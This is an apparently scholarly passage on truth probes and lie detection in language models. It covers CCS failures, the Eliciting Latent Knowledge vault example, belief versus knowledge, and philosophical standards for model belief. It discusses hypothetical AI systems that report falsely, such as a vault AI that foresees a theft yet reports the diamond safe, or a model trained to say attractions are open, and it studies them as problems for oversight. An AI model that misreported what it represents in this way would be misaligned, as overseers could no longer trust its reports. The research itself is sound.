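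A second theorem shows that reversing a trained probe's answers on the right pairs can turn it into any classifier without changing the loss. Suppose the probe's outputs for a pair are .9 and .2. Replacing each output p with 1 − p gives .1 and .8, which reverses the answer, and the consistency loss is .01 either way. The original confidence loss would fall from .04 to .01, because it measures only how close the smaller output is to 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetrical version that also measures closeness to 1, and this is .01 in both cases.

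These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can only detect features that the hidden states represent linearly, and they probably don't represent the number of letters in a question that way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth rather than any other feature it could express, so which feature it finds depends on the model, the prompt and the details of training. The case for CCS therefore has to be empirical.

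### Probes that found someone's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then looked for cases in which the probe finds something else. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews followed by the claim that the review was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" after a random half of the reviews and "Shed" after the rest. The probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

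This is puzzling at first because CCS looks for something that differs between the two texts in a pair, and both end with the same added word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. A model may represent combinations of features, such as whether the text says "positive" or the added word is "Banana", but not both. With "Banana", this combined feature is present in the "negative" text and absent from the "positive" one. With "Shed", the reverse is true. The feature therefore takes opposite values in every pair, as the loss requires, and the added word alone determines which text has which value.

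In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, as did two standard methods that ignore the rule about negations. A logistic regression trained with labels still classified the reviews accurately, so the information was in the hidden states and the methods trained without labels had picked up something more prominent. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

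Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only have detected whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" in the text matched, rather than finding a representation of Alice's beliefs.

A third experiment avoids this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a passage, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. But the texts in each contrast pair ended with a report of what Alice says, such as "Alice says 'Choice 1'". That report is arguably true if it gives the answer she would give, even when the answer is wrong. A probe that tracked whether the model believed the report could therefore produce the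 same result. The experiment does not show whether the probes found Alice's opinion or the model's own view, and a user who had only a probe's output could not tell either.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied PCA to the differences between the hidden states in each pair. PCA does not use the rule that probabilities add up to 1, yet it agreed with CCS much more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Burns and colleagues had already found that a version of PCA scored 70.1% on average, against 71.2% for CCS. Most of CCS's success may therefore come from the contrast pairs, which hold nearly everything constant except the answer.

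Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes with one loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS did well, the confidence loss alone gave accuracies from 81% to 100%, while the consistency loss alone gave 60% to 70%. They found that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, and truth is often one of these when the contrast pairs are well made. The consistency loss, which encodes the rule of logic that motivated the method, therefore contributed rather little on these datasets. It may contribute more elsewhere. When they probed the full stop at the end of statements about cities instead of the answer itself, PCA, which looks only for directions of high variance, scored 51%, while the typical CCS probe scored 98%.

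### What later methods repaired

Some of these faults now have remedies. CCS can give different results from different random starts. In Schouten and Bloem's tests, accuracy on one dataset ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starts. They replaced the gradual training with an equation that has an exact solution, so the same data always give the same probe. They look for directions along which the sum of the two hidden states in a pair is close to zero compared with how much the states vary along that direction. The solution ranks these directions, and if none clearly ranks first, the pairs may differ in more than one respect.

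This warning appeared with COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. The top-ranked direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time and probably relates to truth, but Schouten and Bloem identified it by comparing its predictions with the labels. Without labels, they could have learned from the ranking that there were two candidates, but not which one related to truth.

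To deal with distracting words like "Banana", Laurito and colleagues averaged the two hidden states in each pair, which cancels out whatever differs between them. They then grouped pairs with similar averages and normalised each group separately. A word added to both texts in a pair affects the average, so pairs with the same word tend to end up in the same group, and the normalisation removes the word's influence. In the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a logistic regression trained with labels. Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. For example, if the model simulates a character who has a view on every question, the character accepts one text in each pair and rejects the other. The character's view therefore cancels out of the average, just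 as truth does, and the normalisation does not remove it.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) test how a trained CCS probe handles negation. They run it on a harmful claim and its safe counterpart, each followed by "Yes" and by "No". One of their measures, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. If the probe gives the safe claim .85 with "Yes" and .15 with "No", and the harmful claim .88 with "Yes" and .12 with "No", the index is .85 × .88 + .15 × .12, or about .77. If the safe claim gets .92 and .08 instead, and the harmful claim .14 and .86, the index is .92 × .14 + .08 × .86, or about .20.

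A probe that gives contradictory scores in this way is a poor candidate for a belief detector, so the check is worth making. But Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the scores as the model's beliefs, though they note that the scores are not probabilities in the classical sense. Their safe claims, such as that women are effective leaders in many fields, are also the ones that people approve of, so a probe for social approval could pass the test with a low index.

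The newest and broadest test found had less encouraging results. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are, because truth is the most prominent feature, true and false cases are equally common, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets that remove each of these advantages and tested CCS, PCA, prompting methods, and probes trained with labels on an easier task. No method did reliably well on any of the three problems.

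For the first, they used political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods found the political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. This is harder to dismiss than the "Banana" result because nobody had deliberately added the distraction.

The second problem, unbalanced data, is predictable from the normalisation in CCS. If every claim in the training set is true, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. Someone looking for rare lies among mostly honest answers would have similarly unbalanced data.

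Canavan and colleagues created the third problem by mixing solutions to maths problems with claims about what is politically right. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and intermediate ones to the politics. The CCS loss works against this because it penalises intermediate outputs even on questions where the model has no view.

They also tried combining several probes trained without labels, in the hope that one had found truth, and adding labelled examples from an easier task to guide the search. Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither reliably solved the problems. Like Burns and colleagues, they used labels to decide which end of each unlabelled probe's scale meant "true".

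Future methods could impose more of the rules that beliefs should obey. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to rule out crude distractions but not the opinions of other people, which obey most of the same rules. They discuss Burns's reply that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since a language model benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Even with a short list, researchers would need something other than consistency to tell which feature represented the model's own beliefs, because every feature on the list would have passed that test.

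## Latent knowledge in place of belief

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world when people can't check the answer. Later probe papers took the phrase "latent knowledge" from this problem, including one by Burns and colleagues, who looked for such knowledge in hidden states a year later. The 2021 paper was not about lying, but its word "knowledge" now appears in a definition of dishonesty where the definition of lying has "belief", and this changes which statements count as lies.

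### The vault and its reporter

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. People do not know how to operate its many sensors and mechanical devices, so an AI system does. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would approve of.

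Some actions would lose the diamond but still produce a good video, such as swapping the diamond for a convincing fake or tampering with the camera. The people watching could not tell, but the predictor can only predict the video correctly by taking the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues are therefore inclined to say that it "knows" about the tampering.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a second output, the reporter, to a predictor model. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Researchers would train it on simple cases, where people can see what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases that people cannot follow. A truth probe is much like a small reporter, because it also reads a model's internal states and learns from questions that people can answer.

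To show how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its position into the person's terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

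If a thief visibly walks off with the diamond, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is there. People cannot label this second case correctly, so the training data do not include it. The two reporters give the same answers on the cases people can label, so they get the same penalty. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator gets a lower penalty because it copies their mistakes. Levinstein and Herrmann raise a similar worry, that a probe may track what people accept.

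The human simulator may also be simpler than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Their imagined predictor tracks individual cells, while the people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks, and think in terms of moving objects. A direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator grows more slowly because it stores only how people expect the objects to behave. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler, which could make it easier for training to find.

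### What "know" means in the vault

Christiano and colleagues write that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of knowledge. Instead, they list seven signs that a system knew better than it answered. Suppose the system answers that the diamond is in the room when it is gone. The system very probably knew that it was gone if

- the question is plainly about something in the world, such as the diamond,
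- the right answer and the given answer are very different,
- the thing in question has effects that people can observe and roughly understand,
- the system understands how people use the words, and would answer correctly in cases where people could tell,
- the thing makes a difference to how well the system does at its training task,
- some feature of the system's computation is reliably correlated with the thing, and the system does better because of this,
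- and the same feature helped on this occasion, so that the system's output suits a world in which the diamond is gone better than one in which it is there.

They do not claim that knowledge requires all of these, and they leave the final decision to human judgement. They stop there because their method is to look for cases in which a training strategy fails, and for every existing strategy they can describe a failure in which the system clearly knew the right answer. They expect to have made significant progress by the time the only remaining failures are debatable.

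This is a sensible way to find faults in training strategies. It is less useful for deciding whether a chatbot knew better when it gave a wrong answer, because that question is often debatable from the start.

The seven signs also assume that the system is right, since they describe a wrong answer given in place of a better one. But a direct translator passes on whatever the predictor represents, including its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues recognise this when they consider having a person operate the vault and try to fool everyone watching. Sometimes the trick fools the AI too, and the direct translator then answers wrongly. Because the predictor's state is mistaken in such cases, "belief" would be a better word for it than "knowledge".

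None of this is a fault in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", given its aim. The report says its questions are about the outside world, not about whether the AI is "lying", and it sets aside the definition of honesty, among other problems. It does call the direct translator honest, however, and later work took up the link between knowledge and honesty.

### The word in later work

Others used the word "knowledge" in various ways. Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a notice of a talk by Christiano, describes it as something a system builds up because it helps with the training task. For example, a video model might predict the next frame by inferring how fast objects are moving. But what helps a language model is not always true, because people often write things that are false. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a research group's project page, switches from models' "beliefs" to what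 they "know" within one sentence. Burns and colleagues put both words in quotation marks but stated their goal as answering each question correctly, which requires neither.

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly use "knowledge" as shorthand for the information about the real world encoded in a model's weights, and they describe dishonesty as outputting text that contradicts this knowledge. For this they cite *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on developing AI that does not lie.

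*Truthful AI* defines honesty in terms of belief. It calls an AI system honest if it makes only statements that it believes, truthful if its statements are all or almost all true, and undeluded if its beliefs are all or almost all true. A system that is perfectly honest and perfectly undeluded must also be truthful. If its beliefs are false, an honest system will sometimes say false things and a dishonest one may say true things. *Truthful AI* notes that we have to characterise an AI system's beliefs before we can characterise its honesty.

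Other work has kept to this definition. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which studies honesty through models' internal representations, says that an honest model asserts only what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something "believed" to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that the system assesses to be true. It calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot tell what a system assesses to be true.

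A model can encode information without holding the corresponding belief. After a model reads "25 + 17 = 52", its hidden states may contain all three numbers, which is enough to work out that the sum is wrong, but the model may not have done so. Similarly, a detective's notebook may contain all the clues that point to the gardener before the detective suspects him. If the detective says at that point that the gardener is innocent, he contradicts his notes, but he is not lying.

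### Four cases of saying that a museum is open

Knowledge, in the ordinary sense, requires more than belief. It is factive, which means that we can know only what is true. Someone with an old guidebook can believe that a museum is shut on Mondays, but cannot know it if the museum is open then. Philosophers usually add that a true belief is not enough for knowledge, because it may be a lucky guess.

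Suppose a language model tells a tourist that the museum is open on Mondays. The museum may be open or shut, and the model may represent it as open or shut, which gives four cases. If we assume that the representation is a belief and that the model makes a genuine assertion, the table shows which cases count as lies under four definitions.

| The museum is | The model represents it as | Believed false | Believed false and actually false | Contradicts what the model knows | Any false output |
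|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | No | No | No | No |
| Open | Shut | Lie | No | No | No |
| Shut | Open | No | No | No | Lie |
| Shut | Shut | Lie | Lie | Lie, if the model's belief is knowledge | Lie |

The definitions can disagree only when the model is mistaken, or when its belief is true but falls short of knowledge.

Suppose the museum has started opening on Mondays, but the model's training data are out of date, so it still represents the museum as shut that day. Its developer has trained it to tell tourists that every attraction is open. When the model says that the museum is open on Mondays, it is lying by the belief definition, as Sartre's prisoner is. But it does not contradict anything it knows, because it cannot know that the museum is shut when the museum is open. A researcher who looks only for contradictions of knowledge will not count this as a lie.

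Suppose the museum is shut, but the model represents it as open and says so. This is an honest mistake, and only the last definition counts it as a lie. Strictly speaking, the model does not contradict what it knows either, but researchers who define lying this way may still conclude that it does, because they often have only the correct answers to go by. A probe trained on those answers may classify the museum as shut by drawing on information that the model encodes but has not used. The researchers could then describe the model's sincere answer as contradicting its knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows.

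How much these differences matter depends partly on whether lies must be false. For objectivists, who think they must, replacing belief with knowledge changes little. The two definitions differ only when the model's belief is true but isn't knowledge, for example because it rests on a coincidence in the training data. For subjectivists, who think a lie can be true, the knowledge definition also excludes every lie told from a mistaken belief.

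If a model has no false beliefs about a subject, its beliefs differ from knowledge only when they are true by luck. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) gives some reason to hope that false beliefs are rare on ordinary questions. As a simplifying assumption, it hypothesises that when a commonly used model answers a general-knowledge question incorrectly, it is more likely to be making something up than to have learned a false belief. It excludes TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions.

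Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not justify treating every false output as a lie. A made-up answer that contradicts none of the model's beliefs is a lie only if saying something without believing it is enough for lying.

The choice of definition can have a large effect on the score of a lie detector. Imagine that a model makes 1,000 statements, divided as follows:

| | Model believes it | Model disbelieves it |
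|---|---|---|
| True statement | 700 | 30 |
| False statement | 200 | 70 |

Under the belief definition, the model tells 100 lies. If a detector flags exactly those 100, but researchers score it against the 270 false statements, it will seem to have missed 200 lies and raised 30 false alarms. A detector that flagged exactly the false statements, whatever the model believed, would get a perfect score.

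### Models trained to answer as Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 17 = 42 and accepts 25 + 17 = 52. In another dataset, he takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital. They trained one "quirky" model for each combination of 12 datasets and eight base models, 96 in total.

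Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the prompts with Alice, where the model has learned to give the correct answer, so a probe could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's output. They then tested the probes on the prompts with Bob, where the two often differ. Probes in the middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer when the model gave Bob's. Probes in later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead.

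For the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives .5, and the best method, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, scored .79.

They compared this score of .79 with a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling was .87, the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The floor was the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his contexts, which was about .55, judging by their figures. The best method therefore recovered (.79 − .55) / (.87 − .55), or 75%, of the gap. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%. CCS was less accurate on the prompts it was trained on, but it rarely switched to following the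 model's output.

These results show that training a model to give wrong answers doesn't necessarily remove the right answers from its hidden states, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to recover them. But the wording of the prompts gives reason to doubt that the models were lying. In the dataset about capitals, the question is whether Bob thinks that a city is the capital. If Bob wrongly thinks so, "Yes" is the correct answer. In the addition dataset, the model completes a line that begins with Bob's name, much as a novelist writes a character's dialogue. In both cases, a probe could find the correct answer to the underlying question without the model having asserted anything it believes to be false.

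The results also don't show whether the probes found the model's beliefs, because Mallen and colleagues scored the probes against the correct answers. A better test of belief would check whether the probes make the same mistakes as the model on questions it gets wrong even when the prompt names Alice.

Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered several hypotheses about how the models represent Alice's and Bob's answers. Under one, the hidden states contain both characters' answers in every context. Under another, the "Chameleon" hypothesis, only the truth or some typical character's view is present in every context, and the model adjusts its output to fit. They conclude that the models have "context-independent" representations of knowledge. But if Bob's answers are also present when the model answers as Alice, a representation can persist across contexts without being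 the model's own belief. If a typical character's view persists, it may be closer to common opinion than to the truth.

Mallen and colleagues also changed the hidden states along the probes' directions to test the effect on the models' outputs. The effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes generalised best. They suggest that the models may have processed the altered states poorly, so the small effects are weak evidence either way about whether the models use these directions.

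Another of their methods looked for anomalies instead of trying to recover the right answer. They recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs across the layers for Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions that produced an unusual pattern. With probes trained on labels, this distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of .94. Such a warning could be useful to someone who has no idea what the model believes.

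### The case for leaving belief out

Farquhar and colleagues defend this practical attitude. They mention the debate over whether language models know or believe anything, but they want access to whatever in a model's weights causes it to make consistently successful predictions. The owner of the vault similarly wants to know where the diamond is, whatever the right account of belief may be.

The defence is sound for her purpose. A probe that corrects some of a model's mistakes can be more accurate than one that reads the model's beliefs perfectly, and when it is, she should prefer it. Mallen and colleagues point out that even a method no more accurate than the existing sources of information can be useful if it makes different mistakes.

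For catching lies, a probe that reads the model's beliefs is better than one that reads its latent knowledge. A latent-knowledge probe can correct the model's sincere mistakes, which makes it more useful for learning about the world but less reliable for judging honesty. Whenever it corrects such a mistake, its reading contradicts what the model says, and the usual inference would be that the model lied.

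The two aims can call for different answers to the same question. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses, while the people who oversee it attribute flu to miasma, or bad air. After ten people fall ill at a party, someone asks the AI whether miasma was present. They treat this as a borderline case, but think the AI should ideally say yes, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. That answer is useful to the people asking, but if "miasma" means bad air, the AI has told them something it does not believe.

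Knowing that an answer is wrong may be enough for the owner to reject it, but not to fix the system. Suppose two vault systems report that the diamond is safe on a night when it is gone. A fake fooled one system, while the other predicted the theft but still reported that the diamond was safe. The first may need better sensors, and the second needs training that makes it report what it represents. *Representation Engineering* similarly distinguishes capability failures from dishonesty, and criticises the usual tests of truthfulness for checking only whether outputs are correct.

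A lie told from a mistaken belief is even harder to notice. Suppose a third system wrongly represents the diamond as stolen but reports that it is safe. The report is true, so checking it against the facts would reveal nothing wrong. But if the diamond is later stolen and the system again reports the opposite of what it represents, it will tell the owner that the diamond is safe.

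## Philosophical standards for calling a representation a belief

Lying, as usually defined, requires beliefs, and some critics hold that a language model has none because it only predicts text. Anyone who rejects this objection still has to explain what would make something inside a model a belief.

### The objection from next-token prediction

The best-known slogan for the objection comes from Bender and colleagues (2021), who called a language model a "stochastic parrot". In the passage Levinstein and Herrmann quote, Bender and colleagues describe a system that joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning" and without a model of the world.

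Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, says that when we give a model the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are likely to come next in human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "The Shire" is a good answer when the prompt is about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed. The model does the same thing in both cases, even though the first answer is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a novel.

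Shanahan adds that knowing which word comes next is different from knowing a fact. A model may in some sense know that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but it may also know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", and "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact. He allows that a model contains knowledge, but only in the way that an encyclopedia does.

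Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the argument confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to make it. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people track the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. A model trained only to predict text might likewise come to track the truth because doing so improves its predictions.

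This reply refutes the claim that a text predictor's internal workings cannot be sensitive to truth. It does not show that any model has beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that it does. They cite work in biology on conditions in which an organism does better with inaccurate beliefs, or with none, and conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. The comparison with natural selection is also imperfect, because an animal that is wrong about where the water is goes thirsty, whereas training penalises a model for failing to predict the next word of a text, even when that word completes a falsehood.

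*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises the related objection that any beliefs a model had would be about correlations between tokens. The investor is again a good answer to the idea that a model trained only to predict tokens can have beliefs only about tokens, since profit is her only reward but her beliefs are about companies. But it remains to be shown that a model's internal states are about anything beyond text, and Levinstein and Herrmann leave this open. They compare a model to someone who predicts coin tosses by estimating the coin's bias, which she cannot observe directly. They suggest finding out which unobserved quantities a model estimates to predict text, and whether these amount to a model of the world.

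Shanahan has another argument, which the reply does not address. He holds that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from the world. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he gives the example of being asked whether a pot is full of water. A person can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot cannot. He also clarifies that his earlier paper meant that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for language models, not that they cannot have beliefs. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as systems gain the ability to see images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot.

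Shanahan distinguishes the "bare-bones" language model, which only outputs probabilities for the next token, from the larger systems built around it. He finds it misleading to speak of the bare-bones model's beliefs because it is so passive. Truth probes read the hidden states of this model, but they may still help identify the beliefs of a larger system, since those beliefs could depend on the hidden states much as a person's beliefs depend on her brain. A probe reading would have to be combined with evidence about what the rest of the system does.

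### Why carrying information is not enough

An accurate truth probe shows that a model's hidden states carry information about truth. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) points out, smoke also carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. Neither has beliefs. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, carrying information is factive, so smoke can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Beliefs can be false, so believing is not the same as carrying information in this sense. Other accounts of information are not factive.

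Suppose an uncle's share tips are always wrong. He is 90% confident that a share will rise, and his niece, who knows his record, forecasts a 10% chance. When he invests his own money, he acts on his own 90% estimate. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the niece's forecasts are not his beliefs because he does not use them to make decisions.

A linear probe can make the same reversal with a negative weight, and we could not detect this from its output alone. We would have to know how the model used its hidden states.

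Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity in a model represents some property of its input:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

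The niece's forecasts meet the information condition but fail the use condition. The use condition is fairly easy to test for the linguistic properties Harding had in mind, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. A model will probably predict "are" rather than "is" after the word "People". If researchers edit its hidden state to represent the noun as singular and "is" becomes more probable, the model was using that representation.

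The misrepresentation condition is more controversial. It rests on the idea that representing something correctly should help explain a system's successes, and misrepresenting it, its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representation does not need the condition. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for belief, because any mechanism that marks sentences as true or false could mark one wrongly. That is correct if we know such a mechanism exists. When we have only a probe, the condition is still a useful check, because a probe for belief should give the wrong answer where the model is sincerely mistaken.

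### Measuring belief without bets

Economists and decision theorists have ways to measure people's beliefs without looking inside their heads. One is to pay people for accurate forecasts, using a rule under which they expect to earn the most by announcing their real credences. Under the Brier score, someone who announces a probability x for an event receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. Suppose her real credence in rain is .7. She expects to earn .7 × .91 + .3 × .51, or 79 cents, if she announces .7, compared with 75 cents if she announces .5 and 70 cents if she announces 1.

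Researchers can offer a language model the same deal, but it cannot receive the money, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care. But researchers can record all of a model's hidden states, edit them precisely, and start again with the model's memory wiped, none of which they can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model. They judge a candidate representation by four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

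### Accuracy

A representation meets the accuracy standard if it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that any beliefs a model has should help explain why it performs so well, and that true beliefs do this better than false ones.

The standard resembles the principle of charity, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis used to explain how we could interpret a stranger from scratch. We need to know what she believes to work out what her words mean, and vice versa. Davidson proposed assuming that most of her beliefs are true. We start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and leave harder ones, such as monetary policy, until later.

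To test accuracy, researchers compare the probe's output with the right answers, using a scoring rule such as the Brier score if the output is meant as a credence. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims that no model could judge, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A confident output on such a claim would be a bad sign. Accuracy alone is not enough because other properties coincide with truth on the statements that people can label, as with Azaria and Mitchell's probes.

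Lewis's version of charity allows for more error, since he would attribute to a person the mistakes that we would have made with her evidence and training. This is closer to a standard of reasonableness, which Herrmann and Levinstein admit might be more philosophically appealing. Developers could fill a model's training data with falsehoods, and the model's beliefs might then be reasonable but wrong.

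For practical reasons, they prefer accuracy to reasonableness as the standard. Checking whether a claim is true is much easier than checking whether a model should believe it after reading most of the high-quality text on the internet. They also point out that success depends on true beliefs, so a reasonable but false belief does not help. They make an exception for models trained on specially selected or artificial text, where reasonableness might be the better standard.

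These are good reasons to score accuracy, but researchers still have to consider reasonableness when they choose the questions. A model trained only on medical texts from the 1970s would probably represent stress as a leading cause of stomach ulcers, because doctors had not yet discovered the role of bacteria. It would be unfair to treat that error as evidence that the representation is not a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this problem by testing only questions on which the model should have true beliefs given its training data. Choosing those questions requires judging what it would be reasonable for the model to believe.

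The accuracy standard allows for false beliefs because it applies only to the test questions. A representation that passes could be wrong about everything else. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and hope that a method that finds them will later reveal a model's systematic errors.

A good score on questions the model gets right is not evidence that the method will work where the model is wrong. The highest-scoring probe may correct the model's mistakes, so it would be better to require a minimum accuracy than to maximise it. Herrmann and Levinstein mention that researchers could sometimes test a method on statements that a model probably gets wrong, though they expect this to be unusual for highly capable models.

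### Coherence

Beliefs should also cohere with one another. If a probe's outputs are meant to be credences, they should obey the laws of probability. For example, a probe that gives .9 to "Paris is in France" and .8 to "Proust was a French author" should give between .7 and .8 to the claim that both are true. The two together cannot be more probable than either one alone, and the probability that at least one is false is at most .1 + .2 = .3. If the probe instead labels claims true or false, its labels should be logically consistent, or nearly so.

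Herrmann and Levinstein require coherence across rewordings too. A model that represents the cup as right of the dog should also represent the dog as left of the cup. They also want the representation to be "rich", meaning a method that works on simple sentences should work on their logical combinations.

Coherence is the standard with the strongest support in theory. Decision theorists usually define a person's credences over a whole system of propositions, and they give several arguments that rational credences obey the laws of probability. Davidson held that states that did not fit together would not be beliefs. Coherence also matters in practice because if a probe gave opposite results for two ways of saying the same thing, we would not know which to treat as the model's belief.

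Researchers can test coherence without knowing the correct answers. But many things other than beliefs are also coherent, as contrast-consistent search showed. For example, the sentences that are true in a carefully written novel are consistent with one another.

Requiring perfect coherence would be too strict, since people do not achieve it either. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful, and they apply the same loose standard to models.

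### Uniformity

A representation is uniform if it works the same way for every subject. Suppose a model marked true statements about cities in one direction and true statements about numbers in the opposite direction. A probe trained on cities would then classify true statements about numbers as false. Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as a failure of uniformity even if the model never made a mistake about either subject. Researchers can test for uniformity as Azaria and Mitchell did, by trying the probe on a subject left out of its training data. But a probe that only detected the word "not" could also work on every subject, so uniformity alone does not show that a representation is a belief.

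Unlike the other standards, uniformity does not come from Davidson, Lewis or decision theory, none of which requires beliefs to be stored in any particular way. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it is meant to make the representation useful to the people studying it. Without uniformity, we could learn nothing about questions we can't answer from a probe trained on questions we can. They accept that a model might track truth piecemeal. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

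Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the tools available for reading it. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers when sentences are more complex, perhaps because the model evaluates the parts of a sentence before the whole. A probe fixed at one layer would make the representation look non-uniform. If a method could predict which layer to read, it might work across many subjects, and Herrmann and Levinstein would then call the representation highly uniform. They see some weak evidence against uniformity in current models, but only relative to simple probes.

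The standard is pragmatic, which limits what a failure to meet it can show. A person might store beliefs about faces and beliefs about arithmetic quite differently, and both would still be beliefs. If a probe trained on cities fails on numbers, researchers should not trust its results about numbers, but they should not conclude that the model has no beliefs about numbers either.

### Use

The last standard requires the model to use the representation as it would use a belief. This comes from the everyday idea that beliefs guide action, which decision theory makes precise. The expected utility of an action a is

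EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s),

where s ranges over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the agent's credence in each, and U(a, s) is how good the outcome would be for her. She wants only a good outcome, but she cannot work out which action has the highest expected utility without her credences.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by editing it and seeing what changes. In an imagined example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it used the representation.

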